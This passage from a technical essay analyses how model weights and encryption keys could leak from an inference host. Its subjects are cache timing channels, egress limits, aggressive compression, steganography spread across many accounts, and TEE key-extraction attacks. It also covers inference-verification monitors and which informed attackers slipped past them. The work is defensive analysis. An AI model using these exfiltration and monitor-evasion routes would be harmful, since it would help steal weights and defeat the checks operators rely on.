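The wait, called padding, is necessary because a cache takes longer to clear if the old partition has changed more of its contents. Without padding, the differences in clearing time leaked 1.4 bits per reading on an Arm processor. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* makes the length of the wait a setting of the partition whose turn is ending. The system's designer has to make the wait long enough to cover the slowest possible clearing and any kernel call or interrupt still in progress when the turn ends. A wait that long also closes the jitter channel described for INTEGRITY-178B.

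### Measurements before and after treatment

Cock and colleagues tested cache colouring, combined with clearing the L1 caches, on six processors. They also tried instruction-based scheduling, which ends a turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. The receiver then cannot use the length of its turn as a clock, but this helps only if the receiver has no other clock. The project collected about 2,000 hours of observations. The table gives the capacity of the cache channel in bits per second.

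| Processor | Released | Untreated | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| TI AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Freescale iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | Not reported | 12 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both treatments worked better on the simpler chips. On the Exynos, the interrupt that should end a turn after a fixed number of instructions arrived late, by an amount that depended on how much of the cache the sender had used. Competition for the TLB explained part of the channel that remained after colouring, but clearing the TLB only reduced it from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the team could not find what caused the rest. Colouring did not reduce the channel below 1 bit per second on any of the six processors.

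Ge and colleagues then tested complete time protection on an Intel Haswell processor (x86) and an Arm Cortex-A9. The next table shows some of their results in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per reading. A result above the noise threshold is evidence of a leak, although they treat anything under 1 millibit as negligible.

| Channel | Processor | Before | After | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
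| L1 data cache | x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 data cache | Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| TLB | x86 | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Second-level cache | x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Second-level cache | Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Length of the switch | x86 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the switch | Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

The x86 processor's second-level cache clearly still leaked, at 50.5 millibits per reading. At 500 readings a second, the rate in the kernel-code test, that would amount to about 25 bits per second. The researchers blamed the prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need next and loads it early. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits per reading, still above the threshold of 4.1 for that test.

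The protection had a small effect on performance. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm for clearing every cache. With turns of 10 milliseconds and padding of about 60 microseconds, the test programs ranged from 5.5% slower to 5.8% faster than without protection. Some ran faster because the program sharing their processor could no longer push their data out of the cache. Padding alone slowed programs by at most about 0.7%. With turns of 1 millisecond, the same padding would take up about 6% of the processor's time, so an operator who can tolerate longer turns loses less time to padding and also gives the receiver fewer readings per second.

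### The missing hardware support

The x86 processor had an instruction to clear all its caches but none to clear only the L1 caches. Ge and colleagues therefore had to displace the old contents by reading and jumping through a block of memory as large as the cache, which works only if the chip replaces old data in the way they assumed. By the time they wrote, Intel had added a way to clear the L1 data cache, but not the L1 instruction cache.

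Researchers turned to RISC-V, an open instruction set with processor designs they could modify. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction called `fence.t`, which clears selected state inside a core. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* tested several versions of it on CVA6, a fairly simple core. Software alone reduced the L1 data cache channel only from 1.63 to 1.17 bits per reading. Clearing the caches, TLBs and branch predictors still left a small leak, partly through the pseudo-random number generator that chooses which cache line to replace. The researchers then cleared that generator and other circuits too, but a channel still appeared occasionally because the clearing signal reached different parts of the core at different times.

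The version that worked instead resets everything in the core except the state a program needs to continue correctly. In nine of ten tests, the measured leakage stayed within the noise threshold, and in the tenth it exceeded it by 0.1 millibits. With 1,000 switches a second at 1 GHz, the instruction took up to 2.1% of the processor's time, and it added no more than 0.4% to the core's area. *fence.t.s* extended the method to the OpenC910, a faster core that executes instructions out of order, as server processors generally do. It closed the channels the team measured inside the core, with an average slowdown of 1.0%.

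A standard instruction will probably take longer. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has a Timing Fences Task Group to propose one, but the group was still looking for a chair and vice-chair in January 2026. An article from RISC-V International advises against using out-of-order cores in any system that needs strong, long-lasting security.

Permitted flows need further hardware support. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) reviews ways to stop the backward leak through one-way shared memory. Copying the data between separate areas of memory is slow, and reserving cache colours for shared pages wastes space. Loading other data into the cache to clear it still leaves a leak. The team is now working with the RISC-V platform Cheshire, whose last-level cache can be divided in hardware and cleared one share at a time, and is adding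 the necessary padding.

### The pump

Acknowledgements can also leak information from receiver to sender. Suppose a less sensitive partition may send data to a more sensitive one, but nothing may come back. The sender still needs to know that each message arrived, and a hostile receiver can signal by choosing when to acknowledge it. Removing acknowledgements would close this channel, but messages could then disappear unnoticed whenever the receiver fell behind.

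In the early 1990s, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed the pump, a trusted component that sits between the sender and the receiver. It stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows a running average of how long the receiver takes to accept messages. The sender therefore slows down when the receiver does, so the buffer seldom fills, but a single acknowledgement reveals little about the receiver's behaviour. The receiver can still influence the average, so the pump slows the channel without removing it.

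On the example host, a pump would suit an added one-way flow that delivers new adapters from the network partition to the model partition. It would be worth having only if the operator also checks or limits the model's answers, because hostile code could otherwise hide stolen bits in them. The pump also doesn't address covert channels through caches or memory traffic.

### When the accelerators must stay busy

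None of these time protection experiments included an accelerator. When the sender is hostile, Ge and colleagues also assume that only one partition runs at a time across all cores, because they think the memory bus channel is probably impossible to close on current hardware. On the example host, the accelerators would have to stop using main memory whenever the network or key partition ran. If those two partitions ran 20% of the time, the accelerators could be idle for up to 20% of the time.

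Other treatments would also hurt performance too much. Fuzzy time with ticks 20 milliseconds apart would delay the model server by an average of at least 10 milliseconds each time it waited for an accelerator to signal that it had finished. Sharing an accelerator between partitions and clearing it at every switch would mean reloading the weights, and loading 500 GB takes five seconds even at 100 GB per second. Noise-generating programs would compete with the accelerators for memory. Fixed shares of memory bandwidth would avoid stopping anything, but Intel's feature for this enforces only approximate limits, which Ge and colleagues consider insufficient against covert channels.

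The operator can afford only treatments that let the accelerators keep working. It can assign the accelerators permanently to the model partition and treat the other channels as follows.

| Channel on the example host | Treatment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Object table and low-space flag | A separate table for each partition | Unused slots |
| Disk queue | Separate queues | Unused entries |
| Late end of a turn | Padding | Under 1% of processor time with 10-millisecond turns |
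| Processor caches | Colouring, and clearing at each switch | A few per cent, on chips with suitable instructions |
| Memory controller | A separate chip and memory for the key partition | Extra hardware |

The last treatment protects the key but not the weights, because the model and network partitions still share a memory controller.

### Test the treated system

Gligor requires measurements of a channel's capacity after treatment, not just calculations. The tests should show that removed channels are gone, that slowed channels stay below their intended rates, and that the log records a test transmission.

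In *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation in Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) says that the vendor and evaluators should test the same configuration and get repeatable results, and that the vendor must test again after any change to the trusted computing base. For a model server, the configuration includes the kernel version, firmware, schedule, cache settings, padding, delays, and every core and accelerator in the deployed machine. Results from similar hardware are a poor substitute for testing the deployed machine, since colouring reduced the cache channel by a factor of about 1,000 on the DM3730 but only 19 on the E6550.

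The choice of receiver can matter even more. On the AM3358, Cock and colleagues measured 5 bits per second after colouring. When they recorded a different timing value on the same treated system, they measured 2,900 bits per second, more than their original test had found without treatment. The sender could slightly shift when a turn ended, and the new measurement magnified that shift. A low result from one test program is therefore weak evidence that a treatment has worked, so evaluators should try several kinds of receiver.

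Slow channels also take a long time to detect, because random variation can hide them in a small sample. Cock and colleagues calculated that detecting a channel of 10 bits per second on the Exynos would take 32,000 samples for each possible input. With 32,768 inputs and 3 milliseconds per sample, the test would take about 36 days of continuous measurement. At 10 bits per second, the channel would leak the example host's key in 26 seconds. An operator protecting a key therefore cannot rely on tests to show that a remaining channel is slow enough, and should remove the channel if possible.

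## Test the bandwidth argument on bulk weights

The bandwidth argument is older than large AI models. In the 1993 guide, Gligor judges the threat from a channel by what it might leak. A channel of 10,000 bits per second is a negligible threat to a collection of 10,000 satellite images, but a channel of only 0.1 bits per second is a serious threat to a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours.

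The arithmetic supports the second verdict better than the first. The key would leak in under 11 minutes. At about 2 million bits per image, the first image would leak in three and a half minutes and the whole collection in about 24 days. Many spies would wait that long, so the threat is negligible only if somebody notices the leak early and the images lost by then don't matter much.

The bandwidth argument applies better to bulk weights than to images. A thief can use a single image out of 10,000 but can't run a model with 1% of its weights. The leak has to go unnoticed until nearly all the weights are out, so the length of the transfer matters more.

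### Transfer time on the example host

The time needed to steal a secret is

T = S / R,

where S is the size of the secret in bits and R is the rate, in bits per second, of the slowest stage between the secret and the outside. On the example host, the stolen bits first have to get from the model partition to the network partition, then past any limit on outgoing data, and finally to an account or machine that the thief controls. A fast channel at one stage is no help if another stage is slow. The GPU channel that Han and Talbot measured at 44 million bits per second connects two programs on the same chip, and anything it carries must still find a way to the network.

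For the 500 GB of weights, the formula gives these times.

| Rate of the slowest stage (bits per second) | Time to send 500 GB |
|---|---|
| 1 | 127,000 years |
| 100 | 1,270 years |
| 10,000 | 13 years |
| 1 million | 46 days |

The first two rates are the Orange Book's thresholds, so even a channel at the book's threshold for high bandwidth would take more than a thousand years to leak the weights. The treatments tested on real processors also look adequate by this measure. In Cock and colleagues' tests of cache colouring, the leakiest chip carried 76 bits per second, which would take about 1,700 years. Their more sensitive receiver picked up 2,900 bits per second on another treated chip, which would take 44 years.

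How long a theft must be delayed depends on how quickly the operator reacts and how quickly the model loses its value. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can intervene, thefts that take days or weeks and give a response team a chance, and thefts that take months or years, by which time the stolen model may be out of date. A thief working on one host with uncompressed weights needs hundreds of thousands of bits per second to finish within months.

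### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a machine or data centre in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. An egress limit complements covert channel analysis well because it also applies to channels that the search missed or whose capacity the tests underestimated. However, the limit has to cover every way out, including maintenance links and backups.

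The idea was current in AI security by 2024, when the RAND Corporation published a report on securing model weights that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues cite for it. The best-documented use by a developer is at Anthropic, whose *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists egress limits among more than 100 new security controls and describes them as more unusual and experimental than the rest. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. It also found that imposing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions.

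Anthropic described these controls as "preliminary" and gave no figure for the cap, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The security standard behind them also does not cover state attackers that specifically target the company. An attacker who can plant a sender in the model partition and run a hidden channel for months is much more likely to be a state than an ordinary criminal group.

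The 2025 document presented egress limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, in case that proved necessary. In a 2026 change log, Anthropic wrote that after initial discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. If that is right, egress limits will have to provide much of the protection against weight theft in the meantime.

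Capping output is difficult because a model server exists to send data out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, citing RAND, report that the traffic through a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes per day. Suppose the cap is 300 GB a day, just above what customers need. A thief could take all 500 GB of weights in 40 hours by using the whole allowance, but would need 167 days if limited to 1% of it to avoid attracting attention. The cap therefore protects the weights only if it is close to the volume of legitimate traffic and something else stops a thief from replacing much of that traffic with stolen data.

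### Compressed weights

The thief can compress the model and send less than the full 500 GB. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a thief could shrink a language model before sending it. Operators already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models must still answer quickly, which in practice has limited compression to about a factor of four. A thief can accept a file that needs a lot of repair work after it arrives.

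The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the closest matches from a learned set of typical values, and stored a few rounds of corrections. They then rebuilt the model and trained it further to repair the damage. The table shows two open models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score (%) |
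|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5 |

The smaller model's MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points when it was compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is just under 14. A standard compression method reduced the same model to chance-level scores at that size. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 7 trillion for training the original. But the MMLU score understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's prediction loss was 3.69, up from 3.28 for the original, so it was about one and a half times as uncertain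 about each next token.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per parameter. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more repair.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They found that the average error in the weights fell as models grew, and that a model with 70 billion parameters showed little error even at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They did not rebuild that model and test it on any task. Brown and Mazeika had claimed up to 16-fold compression in their 2024 abstract for *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* Task scores still support only about that much. The newer paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression is based mainly on weight error.

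These ratios start from 16 bits per parameter. The example host stores its weights in 8, so reducing them to 1 bit saves a factor of 8, and a model already stored in 4 bits would shrink only fourfold. The transfer time depends on the final size, which is 62.5 GB for the example model at 1 bit per parameter. Every time in the table for 500 GB therefore falls to an eighth, but at 100 bits per second the transfer would still take 158 years. Nobody has shown that a 500-billion-parameter model still works after this much compression, but a cautious operator should plan for it, since the thief can spend months repairing the model after the theft.

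Making the weights harder to compress doesn't help much. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model to make its weights less regular, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They also examined a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. An attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though doing so for a whole model looked much harder. Their preferred defence is a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use, which would only help the owner trace the model after a theft. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

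### Many hosts at once

A provider with many customers runs copies of the same model on many machines. If a thief controls a sender on each, every machine can leak a different part of the weights, and the rates add up. One compromised software release could put senders on all of them, because operators usually install the same software across a fleet.

| Rate per host (bits per second) | One host, 500 GB | One host, 62.5 GB | 1,000 hosts, 62.5 GB |
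|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127,000 years | 15,800 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 1,270 years | 158 years | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 13 years | 1.6 years | 14 hours |
| 1 million | 46 days | 5.8 days | 8 minutes |

At 100 bits per second, a transfer that would take one host more than a thousand years would take 58 days if the weights were compressed and split across a thousand hosts. Each host would send about 1 MB a day, which an operator watching one machine would have trouble seeing. The whole fleet would send about 1 GB a day, or about a third of one per cent of 300 GB of daily traffic.

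The Orange Book's thresholds apply to a channel in one system, and Gligor's advice on adding up channels covers only those within one machine, so neither addresses a fleet. A provider with 1,000 hosts should divide the leak rate it can tolerate for the fleet by 1,000 before comparing it with the measured rate of a channel on one host. Its egress limit also has to cover the combined output of all the hosts, because a limit of 1 GB a day on each would allow 1,000 GB a day from the fleet.

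The last column is the thief's best case. It assumes that every sender works, that no two hosts send the same piece, and that the operator doesn't replace the software on any host for two months. Using a thousand senders also makes it more likely that the operator will find one. But a thief who loses a few hosts can send the missing pieces from others, so removing some senders delays the theft without ending it.

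### The answers as a channel

A thief can also do without a covert channel and hide stolen bits in the wording of the permitted answers, a practice called steganography. Brown and colleagues model a theft by this route. The thief controls the model server and many customer accounts, and the server hides pieces of the weights in its answers to those accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

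M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is each account's daily output in bits, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The researchers assume a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, compression by a factor of 32, up to 200,000 accounts, and a share of at most 10%. Their highest values for N and s give the following times.

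| Daily output per account | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

According to the paper's abstract, compression cuts the time a theft takes from months to days. That matches the row with one image a day, but with text alone the compressed theft still takes half a year. Compressing by a factor of 32 also leaves half a bit per parameter, close to the level at which the small Qwen model lost 8 points on MMLU, so the thief who finishes in 3.7 days may get a noticeably worse model.

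The kind of output matters more than compression does. One image a day shortens the theft by a factor of 51, because an image file holds far more data than ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound. The machines that hold the weights would then send out only text, and the theft would take as long as the first row shows. On the example host, an image generator should therefore run outside the model partition, on hardware with no copy of the weights.

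The researchers also estimate the thief's chance of going undetected for T days as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily probability of detection. With p at 0.1%, the compressed text-only theft succeeds 83% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the uncompressed one. If p were 5%, the compressed text-only theft would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts, but the 3.7-day theft would succeed 83% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured p and the model holds it constant however much suspicious traffic the thief creates, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

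Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives some idea of how many accounts a thief could run. It accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million answers from Claude to train their own models. With 24,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the compressed text-only theft would take more than four years, and the version with images about a month. If each of the 16 million answers had been a 500-word page with 5 hidden bits per word, the rate Brown and colleagues consider achievable, together they would have carried 5 GB, or 8% of the example model's compressed weights. But these are only the campaigns that Anthropic found, and a state with a compromised model server might pay for more accounts.

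### Shrinking the answers

Compressing honest answers lets the operator lower the egress limit without affecting customers. A language model compresses text well because it predicts each token, so the compressed file needs only enough bits to correct the predictions, and the receiving machine recovers every word exactly. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced text from real chatbot conversations to 18% of its size with a 7-billion-parameter model, and to about 10% when they added small adapters trained on different topics and chosen automatically.

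They compressed the text further by allowing its wording to change. When the model first rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as it could, the compressed result was 3 to 4% of the original size. Choosing the most compressible versions made little difference to accuracy on the mathematics and programming problems they tried, but they did not test whether readers found the terse answers as clear or useful.

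The most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to a large model inside. On easier test sets, the small model then solved 23 to 72% of the problems that it had at first got wrong but a stronger model could solve. On harder sets, it solved 7 to 38%. Much of the improvement came from the questioning itself. On a set of school mathematics problems, this share was 23% with the large model's answers and 19% when the small model answered its own questions. The large model also had access to the correct solution when it replied, which it would not have in real use.

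The tenfold lossless method is the most practical of these for an ordinary service. However, the machines at both ends must reproduce exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between them can make the text unreadable. If the method worked on all traffic, a limit of 300 GB a day could fall to 30 GB. A thief who used the whole allowance would then need about two days instead of five hours to take the 62.5 GB of compressed weights. That is too little protection on its own, so the operator also has to check what the answers contain.

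### Checking the answers

A language model picks each token partly at random, but a starting number called the seed determines the random choices. Given the same prompt and seed, an uncompromised server should therefore produce almost the same answer again. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use this to look for data hidden in the answers. A trusted server, separate from the one that serves customers, takes a random sample of logged prompts, repeats the calculation with the recorded seeds, and compares the results with the original answers. This takes less compute than producing the answers did, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in a single pass.

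The comparison cannot be exact because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the researchers' experiments, an honest server could have produced more than one value for about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to pass the check can hide data only in the choice among these values. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that this choice can carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked answers could, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. This limit applies to any code the thief might use to hide the data.

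The practical gain is smaller than a factor of 200. The researchers compare their limit with a thief who can send any token, which is worth about 16 bits per token. A thief who already has to write natural-sounding text starts well below 16 bits, so the check slows that thief by less. The paper also gives two different false alarm rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. For 500-token answers, a 1% rate would mean five false alarms per answer, and a 0.01% rate would mean one in every 20 answers.

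The worked example is a 1 TB model behind "1000Gb" of traffic per day, and the time to steal the weights rises from about one day to more than 200. The first figure is right only if "Gb" means gigabytes, since the theft would take eight days at 1,000 gigabits a day. The example also treats the weights as incompressible. If the thief could first shrink them by a factor of eight, 200 days would become 25.

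Checking only a sample of answers can still work. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of picking at least one that does. For this to work, the thief must not be able to predict which answers the operator will check, and the logs must record exactly what left the building.

The most important assumption for a separation kernel is that the thief has no side channels, which here include deliberate signals through timing or caches. The check covers only the words of the answers. On the example host, the model partition could write honest answers while signalling to the network partition through the memory controller. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or trimming their length, since the timing and size of an answer can also carry data. The check makes covert channel analysis more necessary because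 it gives a thief a reason to stop using the answers and look for an unlisted path.

### Watching for a slow leak

A patient thief might change so few tokens that no single answer looks wrong. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, describe a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It first measures how often answers from a server known to be uncompromised contain mismatches of various sizes. It then keeps a running score, which rises when a new answer contains a mismatch of a size that has become more common than expected and otherwise tends to fall. The alarm rule keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and software remain like those in the first step.

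The tests covered four open models and two kinds of attacker. One controlled the choice of words but did not know the seed. The other knew the seed and could restrict its changes to places where honest servers also tend to differ. The table shows some of the results.

| Attacker | Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the seed | All four | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100% |
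| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

When the attacker did not have the seed, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and it gave no false alarms in the tests. This is a reason to keep the seed off any machine that might be hostile, for example by making the random choices on a separate one, though doing so might slow the service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the seed stays secret once a server is fully compromised.

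The informed attacker hid best in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Their honest answers contained more mismatches, including large ones, which gave the attacker more cover. The researchers tested only four models, so they do not claim that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause. They recommend calibrating the monitor separately for each combination of model and serving software.

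The monitor may have missed some attacks because it had so little data to learn from. It estimated normal mismatch rates from 125 honest answers per model. Under the researchers' formula, a kind of mismatch that never appeared in those answers could appear in up to 5.6% of later ones before the monitor counted it as excessive. With 12,500 honest answers, that allowance would fall to about 0.06%. A large provider could easily collect that many, but it would have to be sure the server was honest at the time.

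Stealing bulk weights at the undetected rates would be slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the compressed example model would take about 16 trillion tokens. With 200,000 accounts that each received ten pages of text a day, this would take about 35 years. But ten pages a day is modest for accounts that run automated agents, and at a million tokens a day each, the same accounts could finish in 82 days. A provider that relies on this kind of monitoring should therefore also limit how many tokens each customer can receive and verify the identity of its heaviest users. Smaller secrets on the machine are also exposed at these slow rates. In the test that caught none of the attacks, 250 answers could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

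## Where the argument fails: keys, adapters and other small secrets

The bandwidth argument depends on the secret being large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* applies it to model weights because they are very large files, unlike source code, the emails of dissidents and most other things a defender wants to protect. But the machine that holds the weights also holds small secrets, some of which can give a thief the whole model.

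### What one key can open

At 1 bit per second, the example host's 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes, and at 0.1 bits per second in 43 minutes. The leakiest processor still leaked 76 bits per second after cache colouring. At that rate the key would leak in about three seconds, although the bulk weights would take 1,700 years. Monitoring the model's answers also helps little, because an attack that goes unnoticed for 250 answers can leak several keys.

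A thief may not need the whole key. A well-funded thief who has 200 bits of a 256-bit key can try every possible value of the other 56 bits, about 72 quadrillion in all.

The key is so valuable because operators encrypt weights partly so that they can store and move them with less care. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes an arrangement in which the encrypted model files sit in a registry, an object store or an encrypted volume, and a separate service, the key broker, releases the model's key once a machine has proved what hardware and software it runs. Every data centre that serves the model needs a copy of the files, and backups add more. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers by November 2025, and that a model's weights are only as secure as the least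 secure chip or data centre that runs them. A thief who has the key can also target every place that only stores an encrypted copy.

An egress limit on the model server does not protect those copies. A thief with access to the storage could download all 500 GB in 67 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Encrypted data looks random and will not compress, so this thief cannot shrink the file to 62.5 GB first. The slow channel then has to deliver only the key, so the whole theft takes little more than an hour, compared with 127,000 years to send the 500 GB at 1 bit per second.

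The thief can also take the encrypted copy first and wait years for the key. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* documents a 2022 case involving Secret Network, a blockchain that publishes its users' transactions in encrypted form. Every computer that joined the network kept the same master secret, the consensus seed, in a protected area of its Intel processor. Researchers bought a vulnerable computer, joined the network and extracted the seed, which would have let them decrypt every private transaction since the chain began.

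An attacker's only deadline was to register a vulnerable computer before the developers closed registration on 4 October 2022, and registering took no special skill. The attacker then had a sealed copy of the seed and could take as long as necessary to open it. The developers began making the seed replaceable, but a new seed would protect only future transactions.

The same researchers extracted the keys for ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs from PowerDVD, a film player. Customers already had the bulk of the data at home in encrypted form, and the keys would let anyone play the discs without the protected software.

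Model weights are in the same position once an encrypted copy has leaked. The operator can change the key and re-encrypt its own files, but the thief's copy still opens with the old key. The operator can only hope that the model goes out of date before the old key leaks.

Changing the key can help an attacker if the scheme is weaker than encryption. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examines lightweight obfuscation, which scrambles weights on a user's own device with little computation. Each new key gives an attacker another scrambled version of the same weights, and comparing the versions may make the weights easier to recover.

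### Guarding the key and the weights separately

A good reply is that a key is useless to a thief who cannot also get the encrypted weights. An operator can therefore ensure that nobody who reaches one can reach the other. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns roles along these lines. Developers who build an application on the model should hold neither the model provider's keys nor unencrypted weights. The supplier of the confidential-computing software should not hold production keys unless it runs the key-release service.

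The reply depends on the storage servers being separate from the model server. If both run the same compromised software, one attack can provide both the encrypted weights and the key. The operator must also be confident that no encrypted copy has ever leaked, including from forgotten backups, which is hard to establish after the fact. The researchers who broke into Secret Network could not tell whether somebody else had done it before them.

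If each copy has its own key, a leaked key opens only one copy. But if one master key protects all the others, the thief can try to steal that key instead.

An operator could also make the key larger. If it split the 500 GB into a million pieces and encrypted each with its own random key, the keys would total 32 MB and take about eight years to leak at 1 bit per second. This works only if no smaller secret can regenerate or unlock the whole set, so the operator would have to store and move 32 MB of keys as carefully as it now handles 32 bytes.

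### Keys that researchers have extracted

Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the server's operator cannot read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt such tools. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that someone stealing the weights would then have to break the same protections that guard users' queries. Researchers broke protections of this kind several times in 2025 and 2026, usually extracting a key.

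Skyfall, by a team at ETH Zurich and Google, is the attack most like a theft from the example host. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine on an AMD server processor. The researchers made this easier by changing the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, though they say a real attacker could reach the same moment without that change. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

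Other attacks targeted attestation, in which a processor signs a report of the software a machine is running. A key broker uses that report to decide whether to release a model's key, so someone who can forge reports may be able to get the key just by requesting it.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind WireTap, an attack disclosed in September 2025, obtained a signing key from an Intel system in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. They then used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network, which sent them its consensus seed.

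A month later, most of the same researchers disclosed *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack on newer servers. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. With the stolen keys, they passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential computing while running the work on unprotected GPUs. They also took Secret Network's master key directly from a protected program, without forging a report.

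AMD's processors sign their reports in a separate security processor, which TEE.fail did not break. But *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) warns that any cryptographic operation inside the virtual machine could still leak a private key to TEE.fail. On the first generation of AMD processors with this feature, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root seed from which a processor derives its signing keys. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, so a report of fully updated firmware from such a machine proves little. AMD answered that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

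All of these attacks were research demonstrations, and none used a covert channel between partitions. WireTap and TEE.fail need physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. Skyfall needs control of the hypervisor. On the example host the separation kernel takes the hypervisor's place, so the attack would work only if the kernel had already failed. The cases are better evidence of what a capable attacker looks for. The researchers repeatedly targeted a short key or seed because, once they had it, they could get the large secrets that depended on it without further effort.

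### Adapters

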